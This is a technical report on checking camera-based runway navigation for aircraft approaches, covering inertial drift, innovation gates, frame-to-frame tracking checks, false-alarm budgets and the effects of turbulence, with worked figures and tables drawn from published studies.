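Engineers often state accelerometer bias in milli-g, or thousandths of the acceleration of gravity. The table below includes biases of 1 milli-g (0.0098 m/s²) and, for a much better accelerometer, 0.05 milli-g.

The filter's initial errors can matter more than the quality of the accelerometer. If the filter's velocity estimate is wrong by δv, the position error grows as δv · t. If its estimate of pitch or roll is wrong by a small angle θ (in radians), it subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, leaving a false horizontal acceleration of gθ, where g is 9.8 m/s². A gyroscope bias ω makes the tilt error grow, so the resulting position error increases with the cube of time.

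| Source of error | Position error | After 10 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer bias of 1 milli-g | ½ b t² | 0.5 m | 18 m |
| Accelerometer bias of 0.05 milli-g | ½ b t² | 2.5 cm | 0.9 m |
| Initial velocity error of 0.1 m/s | δv · t | 1 m | 6 m |
| Initial tilt error of 0.01 degrees | ½ g θ t² | 9 cm | 3 m |
| Gyroscope bias of 0.01 degrees per hour | g ω t³ / 6 | under 1 mm | 2 cm |

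The prediction can therefore be poor even with a good IMU. With the better accelerometer, velocity error causes most of the drift at both times. The filter has to estimate velocity and tilt from satellite navigation positions or earlier camera measurements, and any error in those measurements carries into the prediction.

P grows with the expected drift, so the gate widens. Combining the table's errors for the better accelerometer gives a sideways uncertainty of about 7 m after 60 seconds. At 3.7 standard deviations, the gate extends about 25 m to each side of the prediction. The runway extends 22.5 m from its centre line, so the filter could accept a camera output that placed the aircraft over the grass. After ten seconds, the uncertainty is about 1.1 m and the gate extends about 4 m to each side, or about 5 m when camera noise at 2,000 m from the runway is included.

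### Comparing the picture with the right moment

Images take time to process, so the filter must compare each one with the pose predicted for the moment the camera took it. Otherwise, at a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second, a delay of a tenth of a second would shift the runway by 10 pixels, enough to fail the 6-pixel gate in the example.

The European-Japanese VISION project designed its filter to handle this problem. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, VISION mainly aimed to validate better guidance and control through vision-based systems and methods for detecting and withstanding faults. The project's paper *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* describes cameras that track runway features and measure the aircraft's full pose. The pose arrives late, but the navigation system triggers the camera, so it has the time of each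 picture immediately. At the trigger, the filter starts preparing for the later correction, and it carries the necessary information forward while the vision software works. When the pose arrives, the filter can compare it with the state at the time of the picture and correct the present estimate. The paper reports that simulations confirmed the method worked and that flights on an unmanned fixed-wing aircraft were planned next.

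*Landing site localization for dynamic control of an aircraft* (Rose, Nehrenz and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by Reliable Robotics, describes a similar approach to a longer delay. The system sends the picture to a remote station, where someone can mark the edges of the runway on a screen. The aircraft's computer calculates a pose from those marks, matches it to the IMU output with the same time stamp, and then applies all the later IMU readings to bring the pose up to date. In one version, parts of the camera's pose replace the corresponding parts of the inertial output. An innovation test would fit just before that replacement, when the two poses refer to the same instant.

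### Designs for runway approaches

The German C2Land project reverses the comparison, using an independent position from the camera to check the combined satellite and inertial solution, according to TU Braunschweig's *Optically aided autonomous landing of eVTOLs and fixed-wing aircraft*. Satellite approaches with regional corrections can currently guide an aircraft only down to about 60 m above the ground, because it cannot verify its position well enough to go lower. The project aims to use the optical check to extend guidance to touchdown.

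A large innovation means that the camera and the prediction disagree, but like any comparison of two sources, it doesn't show which is wrong. Rejecting the camera output is justified only if the prediction is sound. If a counterfeit satellite signal has already corrupted the prediction, the filter may reject accurate camera output. When the disagreement is about height, a third source such as a radio altimeter can help identify which is wrong.

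C2Land's software looks for the runway's sides, threshold and centre line, which TU Braunschweig considers much more reliable at long range than corners. It uses visible-light and infrared cameras, with feature trackers to cover brief periods when it loses the runway. The optical system is intended for use below 200 feet and on the ground after touchdown, and GPS World's *Research Roundup* describes its flight trials on a Dornier Do 128-6 research aircraft. *Vision-augmented automatic landing of a general aviation fly-by-wire demonstrator* (Kügler, Mumm and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations and flight tests of the complete system on a modified Diamond DA42, a light twin-engined aircraft. The DA42 landed fully automatically at Wiener Neustadt in Austria using satellite and inertial navigation with optical assistance. InfraTec, which supplied an infrared camera, reports that the project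 is complete.

The inertial-vision filter of Thys and colleagues is tightly coupled, because it compares the measured direction to each runway landmark with the direction that the inertial solution predicts. *Accuracy bounds of inertial-vision aircraft guidance during a precision approach* (2025) specifies a gyroscope drift of about 0.01 degrees per hour, the value in the last row of the drift table. The filter consistently met the accuracy requirement for a Category I approach, the least demanding class of precision approach, when satellite navigation remained available until the final segment. After a long satellite outage, the camera reduced the drift but could not always bring the error within the requirement. This fits the drift calculation, because satellite positions limit the filter's velocity and tilt errors at the start of the final segment.

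Three other designs have published position errors:

| Design | Test | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Data recorded in flight on a Y12 light transport aircraft | Within 1 m at heights of 40–90 m, less steady below 40 m |
| Kraïem and colleagues | Simulated Boeing 747 landings in clear daylight | Sideways: average near zero, standard deviation 0.1 m. Vertical: average 0.8 m, standard deviation 0.7 m |
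| Öman Lundin and colleagues | Six simulated Boeing 747 landings | Below 2 m sideways and 1 m vertically |

Yu and colleagues' flight data are the most relevant to a real approach, but they come from a single airport where the team had precisely measured 16 reference points. The images in both Boeing 747 studies came from Microsoft Flight Simulator. The errors of Kraïem and colleagues' filter rose to nearly 2 m far from the runway in darker conditions. Their simulation used the aircraft's true position whenever the software lost the runway, so it did not test how far the filter would drift without the camera.

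The third design gives a measurement with a large innovation less weight instead of rejecting it. Öman Lundin and colleagues developed the method for brief errors in distances measured from ground radio beacons. If a measurement lies more than a chosen number n of standard deviations from the prediction, the filter reduces its weight by enlarging S until the innovation equals n standard deviations.

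For the example aircraft's camera at 2,000 m, with n = 3, the method would treat a measurement with a false jump of 30 pixels as if its standard deviation were 10 pixels. The enlarged covariance would reduce the resulting shift in the position estimate from 4.4 m to 11 cm in one frame. This is harmless for a single bad frame, but if the false position persisted, the estimate would shift by about 3 m in the first second. A hard gate would prevent any shift, but it would discard every measurement beyond the limit, including good ones.

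Toulouse airport has two parallel runways, and in the same simulations the network sometimes detected the wrong one with high confidence. The filter then used its corners as if they belonged to the intended runway. A hard gate could have excluded many of these detections. Seen from 6,000 m, a parallel runway 300 m to one side of the intended one would appear 150 pixels away from it. With a sideways uncertainty of 50 m, the example aircraft's gate would extend 93 pixels and reject the wrong runway. With an uncertainty of 100 m, the gate would extend 186 pixels and the wrong runway would pass.

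## What does following runway features from frame to frame add?

The innovation test compares each camera output with the filter's estimate, so a poor estimate weakens it. Following individual runway features through the video adds checks that depend less on that estimate. A runway is flat, rigid and fixed to the ground, which limits how its image can change as the aircraft descends.

### From detections to tracks

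A tracker predicts where each feature will appear in the next frame, using the feature's recent motion or IMU data, and searches near that point for a match. It updates the track if it finds one; otherwise it carries the prediction forward for a few frames and drops the track if the misses continue. A new track usually has to last several frames before the software relies on it.

Shoouri and colleagues' system matches each camera frame against reference pictures taken in a simulator along the ideal approach path and marked by hand. It checks only the picture that matched the previous frame and the two after it, which saves time but assumes that the aircraft keeps moving forward along the path. About 20 m from the runway, the system switches from the runway corners to the aiming-point markings because the corners are leaving the picture. A monitor has to allow for this switch, or it will treat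 the missing corners as a fault.

Runway corners are convenient to track, but the tracking is easily disrupted. *LARD* (2023), which introduced the predecessor of the *LARD 2.0* data set, labels each runway by its four corners and notes that this method becomes unstable when something hides part of the runway. *Vision-Based Autonomous Approach and Landing for an Aircraft* (Gonçalves, Azinheira and Rives, 2009) tracks dense image information instead of separate points and lines, which are prone to matching errors.

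A system can also track the runway as a whole. In *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues (2025) use one network to find the runway in the first frame and another to follow it, searching only around its last position. A third network then locates the runway's corners inside the tracked bounding box. The tracker's standard training pairs a reference frame with pictures up to 100 frames away, but late in a landing the runway can outgrow the search area in that time, so the team cut the limit to 30 frames.

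A smooth track shows that the software is following the same object, which may still be the wrong one. If the first box contains a parallel runway, a good tracker will follow that runway for the rest of the approach.

### How a flat surface must move

Any two pictures of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that converts the position of each point in one picture to its position in the other. If a point on the runway has pixel coordinates (u₁, v₁) in the first frame and (u₂, v₂) in the second, then

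(u₂, v₂, 1)ᵀ ∝ G (u₁, v₁, 1)ᵀ, with G = K (R + t nᵀ / h) K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre. R is the rotation between the two frames, t is the displacement, n is the direction perpendicular to the runway and h is the camera's height above it. The sign ∝ means the two sides are equal after scaling the right-hand side so that its last entry is 1.

G has nine entries, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number gives the same homography, so only eight are free. Four corners supply exactly eight coordinates, so some homography will fit almost any movement of the corners, including an impossible one. Finding a fit therefore doesn't show that the movement is possible.

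The test becomes stronger when the system tracks more features or restricts G. Each extra marking adds two coordinates that the homography must fit. G is restricted if the gyroscopes supply R and the system knows n and h. Only the three numbers in t then remain free, which leaves five of the eight coordinates to check. If the IMU also supplies t, all eight can be checked, and the comparison becomes the innovation test.

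Runways are not perfectly flat, but this matters little over short time intervals. If a point 1,500 m down the runway lies 5 m above the assumed plane, then from 2,000 m before the threshold it appears about 4 pixels away from where a flat map would put it. The offset is nearly the same a second later, so the homography predicts the point's new position to within a tenth of a pixel.

### The focus of expansion

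When an aircraft moves without rotating, every fixed point in the scene appears to move directly away from one point in the image, the focus of expansion, which marks the direction of travel. On a steady approach, the focus of expansion lies on the aiming point, where the flight path meets the runway.

For the example aircraft at 2,000 m, the near end of the runway is 24 pixels below the focus. If the runway is 3,000 m long, the far end is 85 pixels above it. As the aircraft descends, the near end moves down the image and the far end moves up. Sideways motion shifts the focus by about 43 pixels for each metre per second. In the earlier example, where the runway detection slid by one pixel per frame, the camera output gave a sideways speed of 20 m/s. Real motion at that speed would put the focus more than 850 pixels to one side, but the trees and buildings in the same images would still be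 spreading out from the true focus.

*Vision-Based Landing System* (2023), a patent application, describes how to find this point, which it calls the "invariant point". The software uses IMU data to redraw the earlier picture as if the camera had been pointing in the same direction as in the later one. It then matches features between the two pictures, draws a line along each feature's movement and finds where the lines cross. Pixel errors keep the lines from meeting exactly, so the result is a small region. If that region lies outside the intended touchdown zone, the system or a remote pilot can abort the landing. The application also proposes using the method as an independent check on other navigation sensors. It describes a design, not a flight test.

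The features must move by more than the image resolution between the two pictures, so the pictures can't be taken too close together in time. At 2,000 m, the near corners of the runway move away from the focus by only about 1.5 pixels in a second. An error of 0.01 degrees in the IMU's measurement of rotation over that second leaves half a pixel of false motion. A calculation based on those corners alone would then misplace the focus by about 15 pixels, or 10 m at the runway threshold. Ground objects closer to the aircraft help because they move through the image much faster. The application suggests using more pictures in turbulence, which reduces noise but adds delay.

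### Time to contact

The rate at which the runway grows gives the time until the aircraft reaches its near end:

τ = w / (rate of change of w) = d / v

Here w is the width of the near end in pixels, d is the distance to it and v is the closing speed. At 2,000 m, the runway in the example is 67.5 pixels wide and grows by 2.36 pixels per second, so τ is 28.6 seconds. The calculation needs neither the focal length nor the runway's real width, so it can expose an error in either.

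Suppose the software assumes a runway width of 45 m, but the runway is 60 m wide. At a true distance of 2,000 m, the software will report 1,500 m. The reported distance will shrink smoothly, and the implied closing speed of 52 m/s is only slightly below the slowest plausible approach speed. However, if the navigation system measures a ground speed of 70 m/s, an aircraft 1,500 m away should arrive in 21 seconds, while the runway's growth in the image still gives 28.6 seconds.

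A monitor can detect this difference only if it tracks the runway for long enough. If each width measurement has an independent error of one pixel, one second of frames gives τ to within about 8 seconds at this distance, which is too rough to show the difference. Five seconds of frames reduce the error to less than a second. Real errors repeat from frame to frame, so the monitor would need more than five seconds to reach that accuracy.

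### Rules against jumps and flicker

Simpler rules need no homography. A runway can't vanish for a thirtieth of a second and return, and its detected position shouldn't jump once the software has removed the aircraft's rotation. Nor can its width grow faster than the closing speed allows. If v is the highest plausible speed and Δt is the time between two frames, the growth in width should not exceed about

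w² v Δt / (f W)

plus an allowance for noise, where f is the focal length and W is the real width. The table shows the growth over a full second for ground speeds from 55 to 85 m/s, the range that fixed approach limits have to allow.

| Distance to near end | Time to contact at 70 m/s | Growth in width over one second |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 86 s | 0.2–0.3 pixel |
| 2,000 m | 29 s | 1.9–3 pixels |
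| 560 m | 8 s | 26–43 pixels |
| 300 m | 4.3 s | 101–178 pixels |

At 6,000 m, noise completely hides the runway's growth in the image, so the rule can only catch large changes. From about 560 m, the rule can also reject a runway that does not grow, such as one in a frozen picture.

The runway's apparent shape also changes predictably. The near end of a 3,000 m runway appears 2.5 times as wide as the far end from 2,000 m away, and 11 times as wide from 300 m. This ratio should rise throughout the approach. If it falls for several seconds, the aircraft is moving away from the runway or the software has misplaced a corner.

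Brief interruptions are normal, because cloud or rain can hide the runway and networks sometimes miss it. A monitor therefore needs rules about how long a problem lasts and how often it recurs. Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies it to a network that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line while taxiing. One rule tolerates out-of-range outputs that last less than two seconds, and another allows at most three such episodes in 20 seconds. A third raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than ten seconds. The monitor can also check how quickly an output changes, add up errors to find a steady bias, and look for oscillations. If it finds a serious violation, it switches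 to a backup system.

He and colleagues demonstrated the design in a flight simulator but did not measure how many faults it caught. The rules would suit a landing if their numbers were changed. Their taxiing aircraft must stay below 5 m/s, so it travels at most 10 m in the two seconds that the first rule allows, whereas the example aircraft would cover 140 m in that time.

### What one picture can reveal

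The most developed monitor for runway corners, by Valentin and colleagues, uses no earlier frames. It compares the corners detected in a single image with the best-fitting view of the runway. Their network produces a map of likely positions for each corner and takes the weighted average, which can locate the corner more finely than a whole pixel. The monitor divides the differences between the detected and fitted corners by the network's reported uncertainties, then sums the squares. If those uncertainties are right, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each coordinate beyond those needed to fit the view.

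Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images from the LARD data set for training and 1,261 for validation. Their three networks had mean errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, and all ran at 30 to 60 frames per second on a consumer laptop. These errors were measured in images 224 pixels across. If a runway was too large to fit, the software repeatedly halved the image's width and height until it did. A runway 450 pixels wide would need two halvings, so an error of 0.8 pixels would correspond to more than 3 pixels in the original.

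On normal images, the sums closely followed the predicted distribution. The researchers then simulated what they describe as a common failure, in which the network puts the far end of the runway in the wrong place. When the far end was misplaced by 184 m, the sums were clearly separate from the normal ones, so the monitor could reliably reject these outputs.

That success may not extend to every distance and runway. A misplaced far end is an error in two corners, and according to *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, a monitor with only four corners can cover arbitrary faults in just one. Suppose the example aircraft is 2,000 m from a 3,000 m runway and the software places the far end 184 m too close. The far end then appears about 3 pixels too low and 1 pixel too wide. The solver can fit the vertical shift by making the aircraft's height 3 m too low and changing its pitch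 by 0.09 degrees. That leaves only the one-pixel error in width, which is about as large as ordinary noise. From 300 m before a 1,500 m runway, the same mistake would make the far end 8.5 pixels too wide, which the test would easily detect.

Inertial measurements would help in the distant case. The false pitch of 0.09 degrees is more than four times the orientation uncertainty assumed for the innovation test. In simulations in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, knowing the orientation at 2 km from the runway cut the bounds on undetected error from 24–52 m to about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically. Using 30 keypoints instead of 4 also helped, reducing the bound on the error along the runway at 1 km from over 400 m to less than 26 m.

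### When all the corners move together

The solver absorbs any part of a corner error that looks like a change of pose, so only the rest appears in the residuals. With four corners, it can absorb six of the eight independent directions of error.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor becomes less effective as the errors in the four corners become more alike, and that if the errors are perfectly correlated, the residuals can be zero despite a serious fault. For example, if all four corners move 30 pixels to the right, the solver finds an almost perfect fit by turning the aircraft's estimated heading 0.6 degrees to the left.

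If this shift appears suddenly, a temporal check will catch it. A turn of 0.6 degrees between two frames is a yaw rate of 17 degrees per second, which the gyroscopes would not have measured. If the false corners instead indicate a sideways move of 20 m between frames, the implied speed is 600 m/s.

If the shift was there from the first detection, no jump occurs. The effect over time depends on whether the error is constant in pixels or in metres. A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle produces a constant error in pixels. If the system takes its orientation from the IMU, a 30-pixel shift becomes a sideways error of 20 m at 2,000 m but only 3 m at 300 m, so the aircraft seems to drift sideways at 0.7 m/s. This is within the 3-knot limit, but an IMU with an accurate starting velocity could show that the drift did not happen.

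Following runway features from frame to frame cannot reveal a position error that stays constant in metres. If the map places the runway 20 m to one side of its real position, or the software has locked on to a similar parallel runway, the image still changes exactly as the image of a real runway should. The corners fit the homography, the focus of expansion is in a consistent place and the time to contact is correct. To find the error, the system needs an independent source of position, such as satellite navigation.

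### Monitors tested on runway images

The tests by Dario and colleagues show how much monitors can achieve without comparing successive frames. They trained a small object detector to find runways and tried one monitor from each of their three families. The first checked whether the aircraft's pose was inside the approach cone. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual values in a late layer of the network. The detector made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways.

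| Monitor | Wrong outputs still accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Approach cone | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

All percentages are shares of the whole test set. Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected almost two in five of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

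They also tested the last two monitors on images with added fog, blur, noise or excess brightness. The image-properties monitor caught most of the errors in heavily degraded images, largely because it rejected nearly everything. In the thickest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of the images. The monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of all images, but it also rejected correct outputs on 66.6%. The monitor of internal values caught far fewer errors. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the images, and this monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images.

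None of the three monitors used information across frames. Dario and colleagues mention methods that look for flickering or inconsistent detections, but they judged each image separately and did not test these methods. They could not have tested them on the original LARD images, because the poses are random, like those in *LARD 2.0*. Ferreira and colleagues used the data set's image generator to make continuous sequences, but the simulated aircraft flies straight down the middle of the approach cone, without shaking or moving sideways. Those sequences therefore lack the motion most likely to cause nuisance rejections by a temporal monitor.

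## How tight can the checks be before turbulence causes false rejections?

A check that uses an IMU can stay fairly tight in rough air. Under the assumptions below, the gate for the example aircraft at 2,000 m widens only from about 4.4 m to 5.8 m. Without gyroscopes, a check that compares images one second apart would need a gate of about 70 m. Both results depend on how many false alarms per approach are acceptable and on how much error turbulence adds.

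### The false-alarm budget

Thys and colleagues derive a risk budget for an aircraft that switches to camera navigation when its satellite service fails. They start from an acceptable risk of losing the aircraft of 1 in 100 million per approach. Assuming ten incidents for every accident, they allow an incident risk of 1 in 10 million, split equally between integrity and continuity (the ability to finish the approach without losing guidance).

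Pilots can often handle a loss of guidance in the last seconds by looking out of the window, so the continuity requirement relaxes by a factor of 2,000, to 1 in 10,000 per approach. The integrity requirement relaxes by only a factor of seven, to 3.5 in 10 million, because misleading guidance is harder for pilots to deal with. An aircraft landing without a pilot could not rely on either relaxation.

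The continuity requirement allows an 8 in 100,000 chance of losing guidance from causes outside the aircraft's own equipment. In this design the aircraft loses guidance only if satellite and camera navigation are both unavailable. The allowance for satellite signals being unavailable is 1 in 1,000, so the camera may be unavailable 8 times in 100. Thys and colleagues assume that weather blocks the camera on 5 approaches in 100, which leaves 3 in 100 for false alarms.

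The false-alarm rate allowed for each test depends on how many tests share the budget. A precision approach lasts about 150 seconds and the design runs one fault test per second, so the budget allows 2 false alarms in 10,000 tests. For one runway corner, the chi-square formula then gives a gate of 4.1 standard deviations. But Thys and colleagues note that the international definition of continuity risk covers only the last 15 seconds of the approach. If only those 15 tests share the budget, the gate is 3.5 standard deviations.

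The table also includes two stricter cases. One tests all 4,500 frames and treats their errors as independent. The other applies the whole requirement of 8 in 100,000 to the camera, as if there were no satellite navigation to share it. The last column uses the 1.6-pixel spread assumed earlier for the example aircraft at 2,000 m.

| Budget per approach | Tests | False alarms allowed per test | Gate in standard deviations | Gate at 2,000 m |
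|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 15 | 2 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.8 m |
| 3 in 100 | 150 | 2 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 4.4 m |
| 3 in 100 | 4,500 | 7 in 1 million | 4.9 | 5.2 m |
| 8 in 100,000 | 150 | 5 in 10 million | 5.4 | 5.7 m |

From the top row to the bottom, the permitted false-alarm rate falls almost 4,000-fold, yet the gate widens by only about half. The choice between 15 and 150 seconds therefore matters little to the design. Running several tests in parallel also widens the gates only slightly. If five tests share the allowance of 2 in 10,000 equally, each gate widens from 4.1 to 4.5 standard deviations. Quartararo and Langel point out that an equal split is cautious when the tests overlap, because the real false-alarm rate then stays below the allowance, but more detections are missed.

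### The missed-detection requirement

Thys and colleagues give the camera solution a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach for undetected errors. They assign 4 × 10⁻⁸ to unusually large but ordinary noise. The rest should go to faults, such as detecting the wrong runway or matching a landmark to the wrong coordinates. The printed figure for faults is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but this is probably a misprint for 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which would make the two parts add up to the full budget.

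Dividing this allowance by the expected fault rate gives the share of faults the monitor may miss. Thys and colleagues assume a fault on 1.6 approaches in 10,000. The monitor may therefore miss 1 fault in 1,000 under the corrected allowance, or 1 in 10,000 under the printed one.

The two requirements together determine the smallest fault that a test can reliably catch. If a fault shifts a corner by exactly the width of the gate, noise will bring the corner back inside almost half the time. With a gate of 4.1 standard deviations, a fault must shift the corner by about 7.1 standard deviations before the test misses only 1 such fault in 1,000. For the example aircraft, that is a sudden sideways error of 7.6 m at 2,000 m or 3.7 m at 300 m. Under the stricter requirement of 1 in 10,000, the error at 2,000 m would have to be 8.3 m, so the apparent misprint changes the result by less than a metre.

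The assumed fault rate is much less certain than the arithmetic. Thys and colleagues started from the 1 in 10,000 suggested in earlier work and raised it slightly, because cameras lack the decades of operating experience behind satellite navigation. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* assumes 1 in 10,000 for each keypoint, independently of the others, and gives the same reason. In its runway example, the false-alarm and integrity budgets are each 1 in 100,000. With those inputs, the gate is 4.8 standard deviations and the test may miss about 1 fault in 80. Thys and colleagues' design allows a far lower miss rate, mainly because its integrity budget is fifty times smaller.

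### Why the assumed spread matters more

A gate of 4.1 standard deviations works as intended only if the standard deviation is right. For a test with two degrees of freedom, if the real spread is k times the assumed one, the false-alarm probability rises from p to

p^(1/k²)

The table applies this to the allowance of 2 in 10,000.

| Real spread divided by assumed spread | False alarms per test | Chance of at least one in 150 tests |
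|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 0.27% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 97% |
| 2.0 | 12% | Almost 100% |

An error of 20% is realistic, since Valentin and colleagues found their keypoint network slightly overconfident and suggested raising its reported standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. Their single-image test has two degrees of freedom, so the table applies directly. Without the correction, a monitor designed to raise a false alarm on 3% of approaches would raise one on about a third of them. Valentin and colleagues warn that understated uncertainties can trigger so many alerts that the system becomes unusable. The correction solves this but also makes the gate 20% wider.

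Those results came from still images. In flight, rough air can increase the real spread while the assumed spread stays the same, which would have the same effect as an overconfident network.

### How engineers model gusts

Two standard models, named after Dryden and von Kármán, describe turbulence by its intensity σ and its length scale L. The intensity is the root-mean-square speed of the gusts, and the length scale is roughly their size. Both models treat the air as a frozen pattern of random gusts that the aircraft flies through. For gusts along the flight path, they give the power at each spatial frequency Ω (in radians per metre) as:

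Dryden: σ² (2L/π) / [1 + (LΩ)²]

von Kármán: σ² (2L/π) / [1 + (1.339 LΩ)²]^(5/6)

The von Kármán model fits measured turbulence better than the Dryden model and puts more power into small gusts. The Dryden model is easier to simulate, because a simple filter can turn random numbers into gusts with exactly the Dryden spectrum. MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Discrete)*, a flight-simulation component, does this using formulas from US military specifications. According to MathWorks, treating the turbulence as a frozen pattern is valid when the wind and the turbulence are both slow compared with the aircraft's ground speed. This is true of an aircraft at 70 m/s in moderate winds but not of a hovering drone, so gust tests on small drones carry over poorly to a runway approach.

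Near the ground, the military models set the intensity of vertical gusts to a tenth of the wind speed 20 feet up. Sideways gusts are stronger, especially close to the ground. The table gives root-mean-square gust speeds for the example approach.

| Turbulence | Wind at 20 feet | Vertical gusts | Sideways gusts, 2,000 m from runway | Sideways gusts, 300 m from runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 15 knots | 0.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
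| Moderate | 30 knots | 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| Severe | 45 knots | 2.3 m/s | 3.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |

A vertical gust of 1 m/s changes the acceleration of a typical airliner at approach speed by about 0.04 g. Severe turbulence should therefore produce variations of about 0.1 g root mean square. Van Es and colleagues recorded swings of up to 0.2 g either way during landings in severe turbulence, which agrees with this estimate.

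The length scale determines how long a gust lasts. At 2,000 m from the runway, the example aircraft is about 120 m above the ground, where vertical gusts have a length scale of about 60 m. The aircraft crosses those 60 m in 0.9 seconds, during which its camera takes 26 frames. Any error a gust causes will therefore affect many consecutive frames.

Evaluations of automatic landing systems already include simulated gusts. *AC 20-191*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), includes a wind model for simulating approach and landing. A developer could run a plausibility check on the same simulated approaches and count how many good camera outputs it rejects.

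### Checks that have to assume the motion

A check without inertial measurements can't distinguish a gust from a false camera output, so its gate has to allow for any motion a gust might cause. Rotation is again the main problem.

Suppose a check compares the runway's position in two pictures, each with 1 pixel of random error. The standard deviation of the aircraft's pitch rate might be 0.05 degrees per second in smooth air and 0.5 degrees per second in rough air. The rough-air value would be consistent with the landing van Es and colleagues simulated. The table shows the gate at 4.1 standard deviations for the example aircraft at 2,000 m, assuming a constant pitch rate between the two pictures.

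| Conditions | Pictures one frame apart | Pictures one second apart |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth air, no gyroscopes | 5.9 pixels (3.9 m) | 12 pixels (8 m) |
| Rough air, no gyroscopes | 6.9 pixels (4.6 m) | 108 pixels (72 m) |
| Accurate gyroscopes | 5.8 pixels (3.9 m) | 5.9 pixels (3.9 m) |

Turbulence barely affects the comparison between successive frames, but it makes the comparison over one second, which is the one that catches gradual shifts, too loose to work without gyroscopes. In the earlier example, an attacker moved the runway sideways by one pixel per frame, or 30 pixels in a second. If the aircraft's yaw rate varied as much as its pitch rate, the gate would be 108 pixels and the check would miss that shift. With gyroscopes, the shift would be five times the width of the gate, so the check would catch it.

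Limits on speed need a similar margin. The rules of Shoouri and colleagues allow a sideways speed of up to 1.5 m/s, while sideways gusts in moderate turbulence have a root-mean-square speed of 2 m/s or more. A heavy aircraft picks up only part of a short gust's speed, but it drifts with a lasting change in crosswind until the pilot or autopilot corrects. A correct camera output could then break the rule.

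### What rough air does to a check with an IMU

An IMU measures the aircraft's response to a gust, so the filter's prediction already includes that response. The remaining errors arise when the camera and the IMU measure slightly different motions or measure at slightly different times.

Timing is one source. When the filter compares a picture with the prediction for the wrong moment, the rotation in between shifts the runway by this many pixels:

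f ω δt

where f is the focal length in pixels, ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and δt is the timing error. At 5 degrees per second, an error of 20 milliseconds shifts the runway by 5.2 pixels, or 3.5 m at 2,000 m. With a gate of 4.1 standard deviations, or 6.6 pixels, the filter would reject nearly one good frame in four for as long as the rotation lasted. To keep the shift below half a pixel, the timing error must stay below 2 milliseconds.

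The image-processing delay need not cause this error if the filter accounts for it, as the one in *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* does. The error comes from any delay the filter does not account for, for example because a time stamp is inaccurate. Some cameras also read out each picture row by row, so the top and bottom of the image show slightly different moments. If the readout takes 20 milliseconds and the filter assigns one time to the whole picture, the timing errors at the top and bottom edges can differ by 20 milliseconds.

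Structural bending between the camera and the IMU has a similar effect. If the camera is in the nose and the IMU is several metres behind it, a gust can bend the fuselage so that the two turn by slightly different amounts. A difference of 0.02 degrees shifts the image by 1 pixel, and a bracket that tilts by a millimetre over one metre shifts it by 3 pixels. Attaching a small IMU directly to the camera removes most of this error, but the design has to relate that unit's readings to the rest of the aircraft.

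Some alignment error between the sensors remains even without bending. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for developing camera-based approach systems, with two virtual cameras fixed rigidly to the aircraft. After calibration against a virtual chessboard, the average mismatch was still 0.54 pixels. The virtual cameras have a focal length of about 960 pixels, so the same angle would cover 1.7 pixels in the example camera. Part of that mismatch is noise in locating the chessboard's corners, but the figure gives a rough idea of how accurately even an ideal camera can be calibrated.

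The simulator's IMU model also includes errors that grow with motion, such as the error caused by misaligned sensor axes. Testing a check only in steady flight would miss this error. If the axes are misaligned by 0.1 degrees, a roll of 10 degrees registers as a false turn of 0.017 degrees about another axis, which shifts the predicted runway position by 0.9 pixels.

Blur and vibration affect the picture itself. When the camera rotates at 5 degrees per second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears each runway corner over 2.6 pixels. If the software could place the corner anywhere along that smear, the added error would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 pixels. Thys and colleagues treat motion blur as ordinary measurement noise rather than a fault, so the filter should increase the camera's stated uncertainty. Vibration adds to the blur and moves the camera between frames. An angular vibration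 of 0.01 degrees moves the image by half a pixel, and an IMU on a different mount may not measure it.

The table combines the main errors for the example aircraft at 2,000 m, rotating at 5 degrees per second. The values for timing, bending and exposure are assumptions, because real ones depend on the installation.

| Source of error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Prediction and camera in smooth air | 1.6 pixels |
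| Timing error of 2 milliseconds | 0.5 pixels |
| Bending of 0.02 degrees | 1.0 pixel |
| Blur from a 10-millisecond exposure | 0.75 pixels |
| All combined | 2.1 pixels |

At 4.1 standard deviations, the gate widens from 6.6 to 8.8 pixels, or from 4.4 to 5.8 m. If the designer kept the smooth-air gate and the aircraft rotated at this rate throughout the approach, the chance of at least one false alarm in 150 tests would rise from 3% to about 70%. Real rotation is brief and varies in strength, so the increase would usually be smaller.

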